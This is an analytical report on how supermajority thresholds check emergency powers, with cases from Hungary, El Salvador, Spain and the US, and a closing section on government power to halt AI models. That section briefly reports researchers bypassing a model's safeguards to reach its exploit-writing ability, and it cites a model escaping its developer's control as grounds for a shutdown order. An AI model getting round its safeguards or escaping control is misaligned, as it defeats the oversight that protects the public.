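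- The Constitutional Court can again review budget and tax laws, a power it lacked in the 2020 case on vehicle tax revenue.
- For the heads of the Kúria and of the office that administers the courts, judges nominate at most three candidates, the president of the republic proposes one of them, and parliament votes on that person.
- Members of parliament may serve no more than 12 years, although sitting members keep their current mandates.
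- Fewer subjects require a two-thirds law.

The nomination rule is the most interesting of these for the question of thresholds. A party with 141 seats can elect or reject the person the president proposes, but it cannot put its own candidate on the judges' list. The rule therefore makes the party depend on people outside parliament, even though it has enough seats to win a two-thirds vote alone. However, two-thirds of the members can still vote to remove the rule from the constitution.

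Reducing the number of two-thirds laws will let a future government with an ordinary majority undo more of what Fidesz, or Tisza, has enacted, but it also removes some protection for minorities in any parliament where no party has two-thirds.

### The dispute over removing office-holders

Magyar argued that Sulyok had failed as president by not opposing the Orbán government's antidemocratic measures. He had promised during the campaign to remove Sulyok and treated the election result as a mandate to do so, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Magyar's supporters also feared that Sulyok would obstruct the new government by sending its bills to the Constitutional Court.

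Fidesz called the amendment an "unprecedented" assault on the democratic order. Its group leader, Gergely Gulyás, said it undermined the rule of law. He also announced he would resign from that post because the new 12-year limit would keep him out of the next parliament. About 3,000 people had joined a Fidesz protest the week before.

The method had a precedent. The closing provisions of the same constitution, which the alliance wrote in 2011, had ended the mandates of the president of the Supreme Court and the data protection commissioner on the day it took effect. The Seventeenth Amendment ended Sulyok's mandate in the same way, a few paragraphs further down. This weakens Fidesz's complaint, but it also supports critics' worry that Tisza is repeating Fidesz's methods. *Ungarn* (Heitzer, 2026) describes Magyar as taking apart Orbán's system with its own means. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism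 Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) reports broad public support for the changes but also analysts' warnings of a backlash.

Defenders can fairly say that Fidesz used its majority to entrench itself, while some of Tisza's amendments give power back to judges. Leaving every Fidesz appointee in place would also have let a party that had lost an election keep much of its influence for years. But the fear that Sulyok would send bills to the Constitutional Court is a poor reason for removing him, because referring doubtful bills is part of a president's job. Magyar's other complaint, that Sulyok had not stood up to the previous government, is stronger, though it better justifies an individual procedure with a hearing than a constitutional provision removing him.

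Whichever side is right, the vote threshold did not affect the argument, because Tisza needed no votes from outside the party and Fidesz could only leave the chamber.

### Emergency law since the change of government

The new government met its first crisis in June, when a heatwave brought temperatures of 40 degrees. It issued a decree to coordinate the response, with Magyar in charge, according to a report by the state news agency MTI in infoGyőr's *Hőség* (2026). Xinhua's *Hungary orders remote work as sweltering heat grips country* (2026) reports that public employees had to work from home where possible, railways reduced speeds on 25 lines, and several municipalities restricted water use. At the start of August the government announced another decree, this time restricting energy use, as the Paks nuclear power station faced a possible shutdown.

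These measures probably did not rely on emergency law. The reports mention government decrees, which the government also issues in normal times, but they mention no state of danger and no parliamentary vote allowing the government to override Acts. The government can send public staff home without that power. The legal basis for the energy restrictions is less clear, since limits on private consumption could conflict with existing Acts.

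Parliament's extraordinary sitting, planned for the first week of August, did not take place. Instead, Ágnes Forsthoffer, the Speaker and acting president since Sulyok's removal, invited Magyar and the leaders of all the parliamentary groups to a meeting where they could question him, according to Népszava's *Forsthoffer Ágnes a Sándor-palotába hívta a miniszterelnököt és a frakcióvezetőket* (2026). The opposition could get information there but could not vote. Magyar announced the end of the measures on 7 August, according to Teraz.sk's *Magyar oznámil ukončenie mimoriadnych opatrení zavedených pre horúčavy* (2026).

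The constitution's emergency rules, in Articles 48 to 56, are largely unchanged. The one notable difference in the July 2026 text is that an ordinary Act, instead of a cardinal one, can now set out the detailed rules, including which extraordinary measures a government may take. The Seventeenth Amendment, which reduced the number of two-thirds laws, probably made this change. A government with 100 seats could now widen the list of measures, which it could not have done in 2020, but would still need the votes of two-thirds of the members present to use them in a state of danger.

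No later reform of these articles is known, but Hungary may soon replace its whole constitution. On 2 December Magyar announced that the government would present a bill on a new constitution that week, according to *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He had promised in July that the public would take part in drafting it. Adopting a new constitution takes the same 133 votes as amending the old one, so Tisza could pass it alone, as Fidesz–KDNP passed the current one in 2011.

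Tisza has also said it wants to make a constitutional majority harder to win, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). This change to the electoral system would keep the two-thirds threshold but make a single party less likely to reach it. Tisza would have to pass the change even though it gained the most from the present system.

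## When a vote threshold restrains a governing party

In 2026, Hungary's two-thirds rule would have forced a government with 109 seats to bargain over extending the emergency, but a government with 141 seats could have extended it alone. A vote threshold restrains a governing party only if the votes it can reliably deliver fall short of the number required. Both numbers are easy to misjudge because a party does not always get a vote from every seat it holds, and the number required can change with attendance.

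### The votes a party can deliver

A party's deliverable votes are its seats, minus the members who would rebel or be absent, plus the votes of reliable allies. An ally is reliable if it supports the government without asking for anything in return. A party that the government has to win over each time does not count, even if it always votes yes, because a supermajority check exists to make the government win over such parties.

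In the parliament elected in 2022, Fidesz–KDNP had 135 seats and could rely on the German minority's representative, who supported the government according to IDM (2026), a research institute in Vienna. Hungary gives a seat to a national minority whose list reaches a reduced quota. Together they could deliver up to 136 votes, against at most 63. The table shows how many of the 136 members could have stayed away before the government lost a vote.

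| Rule | Opponents present | Votes needed | Supporters who could be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of members present | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| Two-thirds of members present | 56 | 112 | 24 |
| Two-thirds of members present | 63 | 126 | 10 |
| Two-thirds of all members | Any number | 133 | 3 |

In October 2025, 183 members voted on the renewal, and it passed with 127 votes. If the threshold had been based on all 199 members, the renewal would have fallen six votes short, and the government would have had to bring in six of its nine missing supporters.

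When the threshold is a share of the members present, one rebel who attends and votes no hurts the government's chances as much as three supporters who stay at home. With all 63 opponents present, the government side could still have won with up to ten absentees or up to three rebels. When the threshold is a share of all members, an absence has the same effect as a rebel vote, and the government could have won with no more than three in total.

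Discipline is the hardest part of the count to judge in advance, as Hungary's Socialist-led coalition found when its draft constitution failed in 1996.

### Why the other parties' power falls to zero

Game theorists measure each party's influence under a voting rule by treating a parliament as a weighted voting game. Each party is a voter weighted by its number of seats, and a group of parties wins if its combined seats reach the quota. Koki and Leonardos (2018), in *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, call a party pivotal for a group if the group wins with it but loses without it. A party that is never pivotal is a "null player".

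Two indices turn this into a number. For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine the parties joining a group one at a time in random order. A party's power is the probability that it is the one whose arrival brings the group up to the quota. In symbols, the power of party i is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include party i, s is the number of parties in the group, n is the number of parties in parliament, and v is 1 for a winning group and 0 for a losing one. The Banzhaf index ignores the order of arrival. It counts the winning groups that would lose if a given party left, and divides by the total of such cases for all parties.

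Suppose one party has enough seats to meet the quota alone, and the quota is more than half the seats. A group of parties then wins exactly when it includes this party, because the others together have less than half the seats. Adding any other party to a group never changes the result, so the second bracket in that party's formula is always zero. Both indices therefore give the largest party a power of 1 and every other party 0, however many seats the others have.

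*Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) illustrates this with two voters, whose weights are 4 and 2. If the threshold is 3, the larger voter is a "dictator" with all the power. If it is 5, each can block the other, so their power is equal.

Hungary went through the same change in early 2015, when the governing alliance lost one by-election to an independent and another to Jobbik. The table shows each side's power before and after those losses in votes that needed two-thirds of all members. The 2014 seat counts come from the Hungarian Observer blog's *Fidesz designed an electoral system*, and the table treats the left-wing Unity alliance as a single voter.

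| Party | Seats in 2014 | Power on either index | Seats after the by-elections | Shapley–Shubik power | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz–KDNP | 133 | 1 | 131 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Unity | 38 | 0 | 38 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Jobbik | 23 | 0 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| LMP | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Independent | — | — | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The governing alliance's loss of two of its 133 seats left it two votes short of the threshold and gave three other parties some power. LMP's five seats gave it as much bargaining power as Unity's 38, because either group could supply the missing votes. This helps to explain why the alliance could fill four places on the Constitutional Court in 2016 through a deal with LMP. The threshold made the government negotiate, but the government could choose the smallest party that had enough votes.

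The indices are less useful when no party meets the threshold. They can disagree. *The power of the largest player* (2018) gives an example in which one voter has 50 per cent of the weight, three others have 26, 15 and 9 per cent, and the quota is 67 per cent. The largest voter's power is 0.50 on the Banzhaf index and 7/12, or about 0.58, on the Shapley–Shubik index. The indices also treat all combinations of parties as possible, even those the parties' politics rule out, and in their basic form they assume that everyone attends. Kóczy and Pintér (2010), in *Az ellenzék ereje* ("The power of the opposition"), applied the Shapley–Shubik index to the Hungarian parliament with absent voters.

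In Greece, a vote threshold did restrain the governing parties. Electing a president in 2014 required 180 of the 300 votes in parliament, so 121 members could block it. The governing parties, New Democracy and PASOK, had lost their third coalition partner and could not find enough votes. The constitution then required parliament to be dissolved, and the opposition party SYRIZA came to power after the election that followed. Koki and Leonardos found that the 60 per cent quota gave the opposition inflated blocking power, and argued that this was a reason to rethink the rule.

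The Greek opposition had a strong reason to refuse any candidate because doing so triggered an election it hoped to win. An opposition's willingness to bargain over emergency powers also depends on what happens if the vote fails. If the powers expire, a party that dislikes them can get its way by refusing. But if their expiry would leave a real crisis unmanaged, the party has a reason to make an offer, as the Hungarian opposition did in March 2020.

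### Separate parties and separate branches

American constitutional lawyers have had a similar argument about the separation of powers. James Madison expected members of Congress to defend its powers against the president, whatever their other loyalties. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", published in the Harvard Law Review in June 2006, Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that politicians mostly follow their party instead, so Congress checks a president of the other party far more readily than one of its own.

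On this view, the number of institutions that must agree to a decision matters less than the number of parties that control them. Hungary's government, parliament and Constitutional Court were separate institutions, but one alliance ran the government and parliament and chose the court's judges. Parliamentary systems are especially exposed because the government normally has the support of a majority in parliament. In *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers*, Gardbaum (2017) extends the argument to parliamentary and semi-presidential systems, and to the voting systems that help shape their parties.

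One reply, The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021), defends Madison's view as a standard of conduct. It argues that the separation of powers has broken down if members of Congress care about limits on the president only when the other party holds the office, and that citizens should still expect members to protect their institution. This may be right about how legislators ought to behave, but a threshold for emergency powers has to work with how they do behave, and there the article accepts much of Levinson and Pildes's description.

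Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, makes a stronger objection. Levinson and Pildes treat partisanship as a fixed identity, whereas Elinson sees party unity as a product of rules, such as those on campaign finance and candidate selection. Parties that are open to internal conflict can restrain their own leaders, which is why an earlier draft by Elinson calls unified and divided government "fundamentally incomplete heuristics." The failed Hungarian draft of 1996 supports this point. Party rules therefore also affect whether a vote threshold restrains a governing party, since a leader who can end a member's career can count on more votes.

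Divisions within a party can also weaken a check. Balkinization's *Party divisions and separation of powers* (2020) notes that disagreements among Democrats delayed the impeachment inquiry against President Trump for months and limited the charges. Whether division restrains a government depends on which side needs the votes. Each rebel in the governing party makes it harder to renew emergency powers that would otherwise expire, but if the powers continue until parliament repeals them, divisions among the government's opponents help keep them in force.

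Gardbaum's later chapter, *Democratic design and the twin contemporary challenges of fragmented and unduly concentrated political power*, warns that spreading power among many parties can also undermine effective and sometimes stable government. This is a serious concern in a crisis, when a small party may hold up a necessary measure to win an unrelated concession.

### El Salvador: 57 renewals

El Salvador's rules on suspending rights are stricter than Hungary's in several ways. A suspension lasts no more than 30 days, and extending it for the same period takes a new decree, as the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Decreto N° 333* (2022) notes in its preamble. The constitution generally requires two-thirds of all elected deputies to vote for a suspension, and three-quarters to suspend the right to a defence and the normal limit on police detention.

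The Legislative Assembly first approved the measure, called the state of exception, on 27 March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days. It suspended both of these rights and other guarantees. The governing party, Nuevas Ideas, led by President Nayib Bukele, then had 56 of the 84 seats, exactly two-thirds but seven short of three-quarters. Three allied parties together held another eight. The government therefore needed its allies' votes at first, but it could rely on them.

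| | Assembly elected in 2021 | Assembly elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 84 | 60 |
| Votes needed (three-quarters of all deputies) | 63 | 45 |
| Nuevas Ideas | 56 | 54 |
| Nuevas Ideas and allied parties | 64 | 57 |

The 11th renewal of El Salvador's state of exception passed with 67 of 84 votes (Centroamérica 360's *El Salvador prorroga régimen de excepción por décima primera vez*). After the 2024 election, Nuevas Ideas could meet the three-quarters threshold alone, with nine votes to spare. Its two remaining allies, the PCN and the PDC, kept voting with it, and the total settled at 57 of 60, as in the 38th renewal (Centroamérica 360's *El Salvador mantendrá el régimen de excepción hasta el 4 de junio*), the 43rd (El Salvador Now's *Legislative Assembly approves 43rd extension of state of exception*, 2025) and the 56th (Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen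 de excepción*, 2026).

The assembly approved the 57th renewal on 24 November 2026, extending the measure to 27 December, as Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea prórroga el régimen de excepción una vez más* (2026) reports. To justify the extension, the government cited gang members whom police intelligence had located in other countries. The suspended guarantees still include the right to a defence, the limit on detention and the privacy of correspondence.

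The short renewal period has not produced regular scrutiny either. El Salvador Now's *Legislative Assembly Keeps State of Exception in Force* (2025) reported that the assembly waived its standard procedures for the 45th renewal at the request of Nuevas Ideas, as it did every month. Only one party, Vamos, voted against the renewal.

The government mainly argues that the measure works. El Salvador recorded 114 homicides in all of 2024, about 0.3 a day, after gangs had terrorised the country for more than three decades. But this success weakens the case for renewal, because the 2022 decree was a response to a wave of killings that has ended. The harms are also large. Arrests had passed 93,000 by September 2026, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). In the first five months, six organisations received 3,186 complaints of abuse, mostly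 about arbitrary detention.

Nuevas Ideas won its present majority with about 70 per cent of the vote, a much larger share than Fidesz ever won. Its supporters can fairly say that the threshold was meant to ensure broad agreement, and that voters have provided that agreement. However, the people most exposed to wrongful arrest are a minority that even a very large majority may be willing to ignore, and Nuevas Ideas can now meet the threshold for renewing the emergency powers without the votes of any party that might speak for them.

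As in Hungary, the majority that renewed El Salvador's emergency could also rewrite the constitution. In July 2025 Bukele's party approved changes that allow indefinite presidential re-election and lengthen presidential terms (Michigan Public, *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential reelection, extends presidential terms*, 2025).

### Spain: bargaining under a simple majority

In spring 2020, Spain's government needed other parties' votes or abstentions each time it sought to extend its state of alarm, even though Spain's rules look weaker on paper. The government could declare a state of alarm by itself for up to 15 days, and could extend it if more deputies voted for than against in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house. But the governing coalition of the Socialist Party and Unidas Podemos had only 155 of the 350 seats. It asked for six extensions, each of about 15 days.

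| Vote in Congress, 2020 | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 321 | 0 | 28 |
| 9 April | 270 | 54 | 25 |
| 22 April | 269 | 60 | 16 |
| 6 May | 178 | 75 | 97 |
| 20 May | 177 | 162 | 11 |
| 3 June | 177 | 155 | 18 |

At first Spain's parliament was almost unanimous in extending the state of alarm, as Hungary's was in its vote of November 2020. Support fell as the first wave of infections receded. The conservative People's Party went from voting for the extensions to abstaining, then voting against them, and the government had to make concessions to smaller parties. For the vote of 6 May, it promised the liberal party Ciudadanos regular consultation and agreed to separate economic aid from the state of alarm, so that the aid would not end with the emergency. It also promised the Basque Nationalist Party that regional governments would share in decisions about reopening.

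Two weeks later the government wanted an extension of about a month, but Ciudadanos would support only 15 days, and the government accepted that. If the party's ten members had voted against it, the extension would have failed by 167 votes to 172. For the last extension, the government gave regional leaders control of the final phase of reopening. The state of alarm ended on 21 June.

Some of the bargaining had little to do with the epidemic. Before the 20 May vote on the extension, the governing parties promised EH Bildu, a Basque pro-independence party, that they would repeal a 2012 labour law in return for its abstention. The Socialists partly withdrew the promise within hours. The promise was also unnecessary, because the extension would have passed even if EH Bildu's five members had voted against it.

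Spain's simple-majority requirement led to shorter extensions and shared control, while El Salvador's three-quarters requirement led to neither, because the two governments differed in how many votes they could count on. The countries do not make a controlled comparison, since falling infections also made it easier for Spanish parties to refuse, and Spain's strong regions gave the smaller parties something specific to ask for. But the vote of 20 May shows directly that the Spanish government gave way because it needed Ciudadanos.

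Needing votes from other parties does not guarantee that a government will face close scrutiny. In October 2020, during a second state of alarm, the Spanish government won a single six-month extension by 194 votes to 53, with 99 abstentions. The Constitutional Court ruled a year later that an extension of that length was unconstitutional, but it had expired months earlier.

An article on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, proposes something close to the Spanish arrangement for Hungary. It argues that a two-thirds majority "practically means unlimited power" there, and that Hungary should abolish cardinal laws and adopt a more proportional electoral system. The proposal relies on the new electoral system to prevent one-party majorities, so that coalitions become normal and even ordinary laws require several parties to agree.

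### Emergencies and democratic decline across countries

A few cases cannot show how often emergency powers do lasting damage. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), puts the figure at 75 per cent, so the estimate evidently depends on choices in the analysis.

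The increase is relative, so its practical importance depends on the underlying risk. If the chance of decline in an ordinary year were 4 per cent, a 59 per cent increase would raise it to a little over 6 per cent, and there would still be no decline in most years under an emergency.

The direction of causation is harder to establish. A government that wants to weaken democracy has a motive to declare emergencies, and a severe crisis can harm democracy with or without special powers. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, a symptom of illness that may also make it worse. Hungary fits this description. The Israel Democracy Institute dates the country's rapid decline from 2010, ten years before the coronavirus emergency, so emergency powers cannot have started the decline, although they may have worsened it.

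These figures compare democracies with and without an emergency in force, so they do not show whether requiring a supermajority makes an emergency less harmful. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019) provides some of the material for testing this, as it records the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. But a study that used only the formal rules could easily mislead, because it would group a parliament where one party has 70 per cent of the seats with one where the largest party has 40 per cent, as long as both require two-thirds. A better test would record how far the governing party was from the threshold at each vote. *The abuse of emergency provisions* (Peltz) examines a related question, the conditions under which declared emergencies lead to democratic decline.

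Such a study would also have to cover governments that avoid the formal emergency rules. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's president issued numerous orders on the initiative of Narendra Modi's government, and together they amounted to undeclared rule by executive decree. A vote threshold on declared emergencies does not restrain a government that can get similar powers without declaring one.

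### How often one party wins two-thirds

Two-thirds majorities are uncommon, but recent elections have produced them on four continents.

| Election | Party or alliance | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, February 2024 | Nuevas Ideas | 54 of 60 | 90.0% |
| Sri Lanka, November 2024 | National People's Power | 159 of 225 | 70.7% |
| Senegal, November 2024 | Pastef | 130 of 165 | 78.8% |
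| Singapore, May 2025 | People's Action Party | 87 of 97 elected seats | 89.7% |
| Japan (lower house), February 2026 | Liberal Democratic Party | 316 of 465 | 68.0% |
| Hungary, April 2026 | Tisza | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

If about 100 countries hold multi-party national elections every four or five years, there were roughly 60 to 70 such elections between January 2024 and November 2026, and these six cases would be just under one in ten. The list is probably incomplete, so the true share may be higher. A stricter definition of democracy would lower the share, because many observers would leave out Singapore and El Salvador.

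Even a small chance of a two-thirds majority at each election accumulates over the life of a constitution. If the chance were always one in ten and elections were independent, the probability of at least one such majority in five elections would be about 41 per cent. In reality, the risk varies greatly between countries. Hungary has elected a two-thirds majority in each of its last five general elections, while one is hard to imagine in many countries with proportional systems and several medium-sized parties.

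The electoral system explains part of this difference. Japan elects most of its lower house in single-member districts, and the Liberal Democrats won 68 per cent of the seats with well under half of the party-list vote. Sri Lanka uses a mainly proportional system, but National People's Power still won more than two-thirds of the seats with about 62 per cent of the vote. Proportional representation makes a dominant-party supermajority less likely, but a party that is popular enough can still win one.

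Past results are also a poor guide. National People's Power had only three seats in the previous Sri Lankan parliament, and Tisza had none in Hungary's. In Japan, the Liberal Democrats had lost their lower-house majority less than 16 months before they won two-thirds. They still lack a majority in the upper house, which is elected at different times. Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of all members in each house and then a referendum, so even with 316 lower-house seats, the party needs other parties' votes.

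## Emergency powers over AI and the votes that guard them

In June 2026 the US government used export law to force two AI models offline for 18 days, and several proposals would give it clearer powers to stop a model. None of these powers requires a legislative supermajority before a government can use it. American law does require a two-thirds vote in Congress to end an emergency that the president wants to keep, but that requirement protects the president's power.

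In this report, AI emergency authority means a government's power to halt, restrict, seize or direct AI systems, training or computing facilities in a declared crisis. The June order had much the same effect without a declared crisis.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department notified Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, that a licence was required before any foreign national could access its Fable and Mythos models, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed a warning from another American company. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards and gained access to the models'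 full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule against diverting goods and technology to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown describes both uses as new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in three published opinions that remote access to software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought it had none.

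On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Lutnick had also imposed the restriction, by letter and with no end date. Congress did not vote at any stage. To lift the order against the president's will, it would have had to pass an Act and override a veto.

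A court could have ended the order sooner. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. But the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the usual court review of government agencies, so a challenger has to show that an order goes beyond the statute or breaches the Constitution, not just that it is unreasonable.

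### What other US laws allow

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the US president declare a national emergency without anyone else's approval and then use special powers in other Acts. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and there is no limit on renewals. An emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, was still in force 45 years later.

After declaring an emergency, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if the threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. In August 2023 President Biden used it to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. A president could probably also use it to keep foreign customers out of American data centres. The act would be hard to apply to an American company that trains a model in the United States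 for American users, because there may be no foreign interest to regulate.

Presidents can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without a declared emergency. It allows them to make companies put government orders ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which could plausibly include computing capacity in a data centre. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make companies report on the training of their largest AI models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act expires on a set date unless Congress renews it.

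| Power | Who invokes it | How long it lasts | How Congress can end it against the president's will |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President, after declaring an emergency | One year, renewable by the president without limit | Two-thirds of members voting in each house |
| Defense Production Act | President | Until the Act's expiry date | Two-thirds in each house, or no renewal at the expiry date |
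| Order under the Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department | No fixed end | Two-thirds in each house |

None of these laws plainly allows a president to halt a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) by an American company in the United States. A president could try to halt one indirectly, by claiming the computing capacity or restricting the foreign staff who work on it. The June order shows how much an indirect power can achieve, since its rule about foreigners also took the models away from Americans.

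### How a two-thirds vote protects a US emergency

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority vote in each house, without the president's approval. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a resolution that never goes to the president. Congress amended the Act two years later, and it now needs a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house.

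If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of 435 members of the House of Representatives and 67 of 100 senators. The president can therefore keep the emergency with the support of just over a third of either chamber (146 representatives or 34 senators), even if the other chamber votes unanimously to override.

In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency to build a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused most of the money. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41, with 12 Republican senators in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override, 38 votes short of two-thirds, and the emergency continued. Under the original National Emergencies Act, the first two votes would have ended it.

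From November 2022, the Hungarian government needed a two-thirds majority every six months to extend its emergency. An American president needs votes only if both houses have already voted to end an emergency, and then just over a third of one house is enough to sustain a veto. The president therefore doesn't need a dominant-party supermajority, but an opposition party trying to end the emergency on its own would. No party has held two-thirds of both houses since the Congress of 1965–66, when the president belonged to the same party.

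The Act lets opponents of an emergency force a vote on ending it, because the leaders of each house cannot ignore a resolution to do so. But a simple majority can weaken this power. In March 2025, the Republican majority in the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that session would not count towards the deadline for votes on certain tariff emergencies.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry. If Levinson and Pildes are right about parties, this Congress should scrutinize the president more closely. It can hold hearings and refuse money. But to end an emergency that Trump wanted to keep, it would need Republican votes to override his veto. He could also veto new limits on emergency powers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible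 Approach*, expects the veto to push AI legislation towards the lighter regulation that the administration prefers.

### Proposals for new powers

Anthropic has published or circulated three proposals in six months, and they differ in how much power they would give the government. Its June framework covered developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research (Anthropic, 2026). Under it, the government could block the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

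In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would allow a model to be stopped only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other department or official could suspend one.

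This is a much stronger check than the one in June, when a letter was enough. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks it is too strong and argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

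Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but still considers the draft a bad starting point for negotiation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the draft. Later that month, Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*). That position seems hard to reconcile with the draft's limits on the states.

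On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His outline for legislation would let the government block training and internal use as well as public release. The test, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026), is "an unacceptable risk to the public", which Amodei does not define. The article also quotes his condition that a "well-defined administrative process" should govern each decision. A qualified agency would block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this something close to a licence to train, since the agency could act even without an imminent danger.

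The October draft would require a judge to agree before the government could stop a model, while the November outline would have an agency decide by a published procedure. A judge with lifetime tenure is harder for a president to pressure than an agency head, but neither decision requires a vote in Congress. The president appoints both judges and agency heads with the approval of a simple majority of the Senate.

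The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that show listed warning signs, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress would impose the ban by passing the bill, so no official would need to declare a crisis first. Lifting the ban would take another Act, which would again need two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoed it.

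The FRONTIER Act, a less drastic bill also before Congress, would let the government stop the deployment of risky models. Its sponsors, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, come from different parties. Hashim prefers it to Anthropic's draft, partly because it sets standards for the outside evaluators.

OpenAI's leaders published their own plan on the same day as Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh points out that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. Their plan avoids giving a government new power but relies on the companies to restrain themselves.

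### Powers in Europe and Britain

The European Union already has permanent powers over AI that require no declaration of emergency. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. National authorities can order the withdrawal of individual AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If another member state or the Commission objects to a national measure, the Commission decides whether it was justified.

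A provider can challenge these decisions in court, but the European Parliament cannot reverse them. Parliament's strongest sanction is to dismiss the whole Commission. This requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, so here too the supermajority requirement protects the body that holds the power.

British ministers could turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law that covers threats to human welfare, the environment and national security. Serious disruption of communications or energy supplies can count as an emergency, so a crisis caused by AI might well qualify. The Act lets ministers make regulations with almost the same force as an Act of Parliament, including ones that requisition property, which could include a data centre. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and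 after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones.

Approval takes a simple majority in each House. A government normally has one in the elected House of Commons, where Labour won 63 per cent of the seats in 2024 with about 34 per cent of the vote. No party has a majority in the House of Lords, so ministers there need some support from outside their party, which comes from appointed members rather than an elected opposition.

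The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, included a narrower power over data centres. It proposed to regulate large data centres and to let a minister give binding directions, without a vote, to the companies it covered when national security required it.

| Power or proposal | Who can invoke it | How long it lasts | Who can end it | Vote in the legislature |
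|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | A government agency | Presumably until the safeguards match the model's capabilities | Presumably the agency or a court | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Presumably until a court lifts the order | The courts | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, by passing the bill | The ban lasts until Congress repeals it | Congress | Majority in each house to pass or repeal; two-thirds if the president vetoes |
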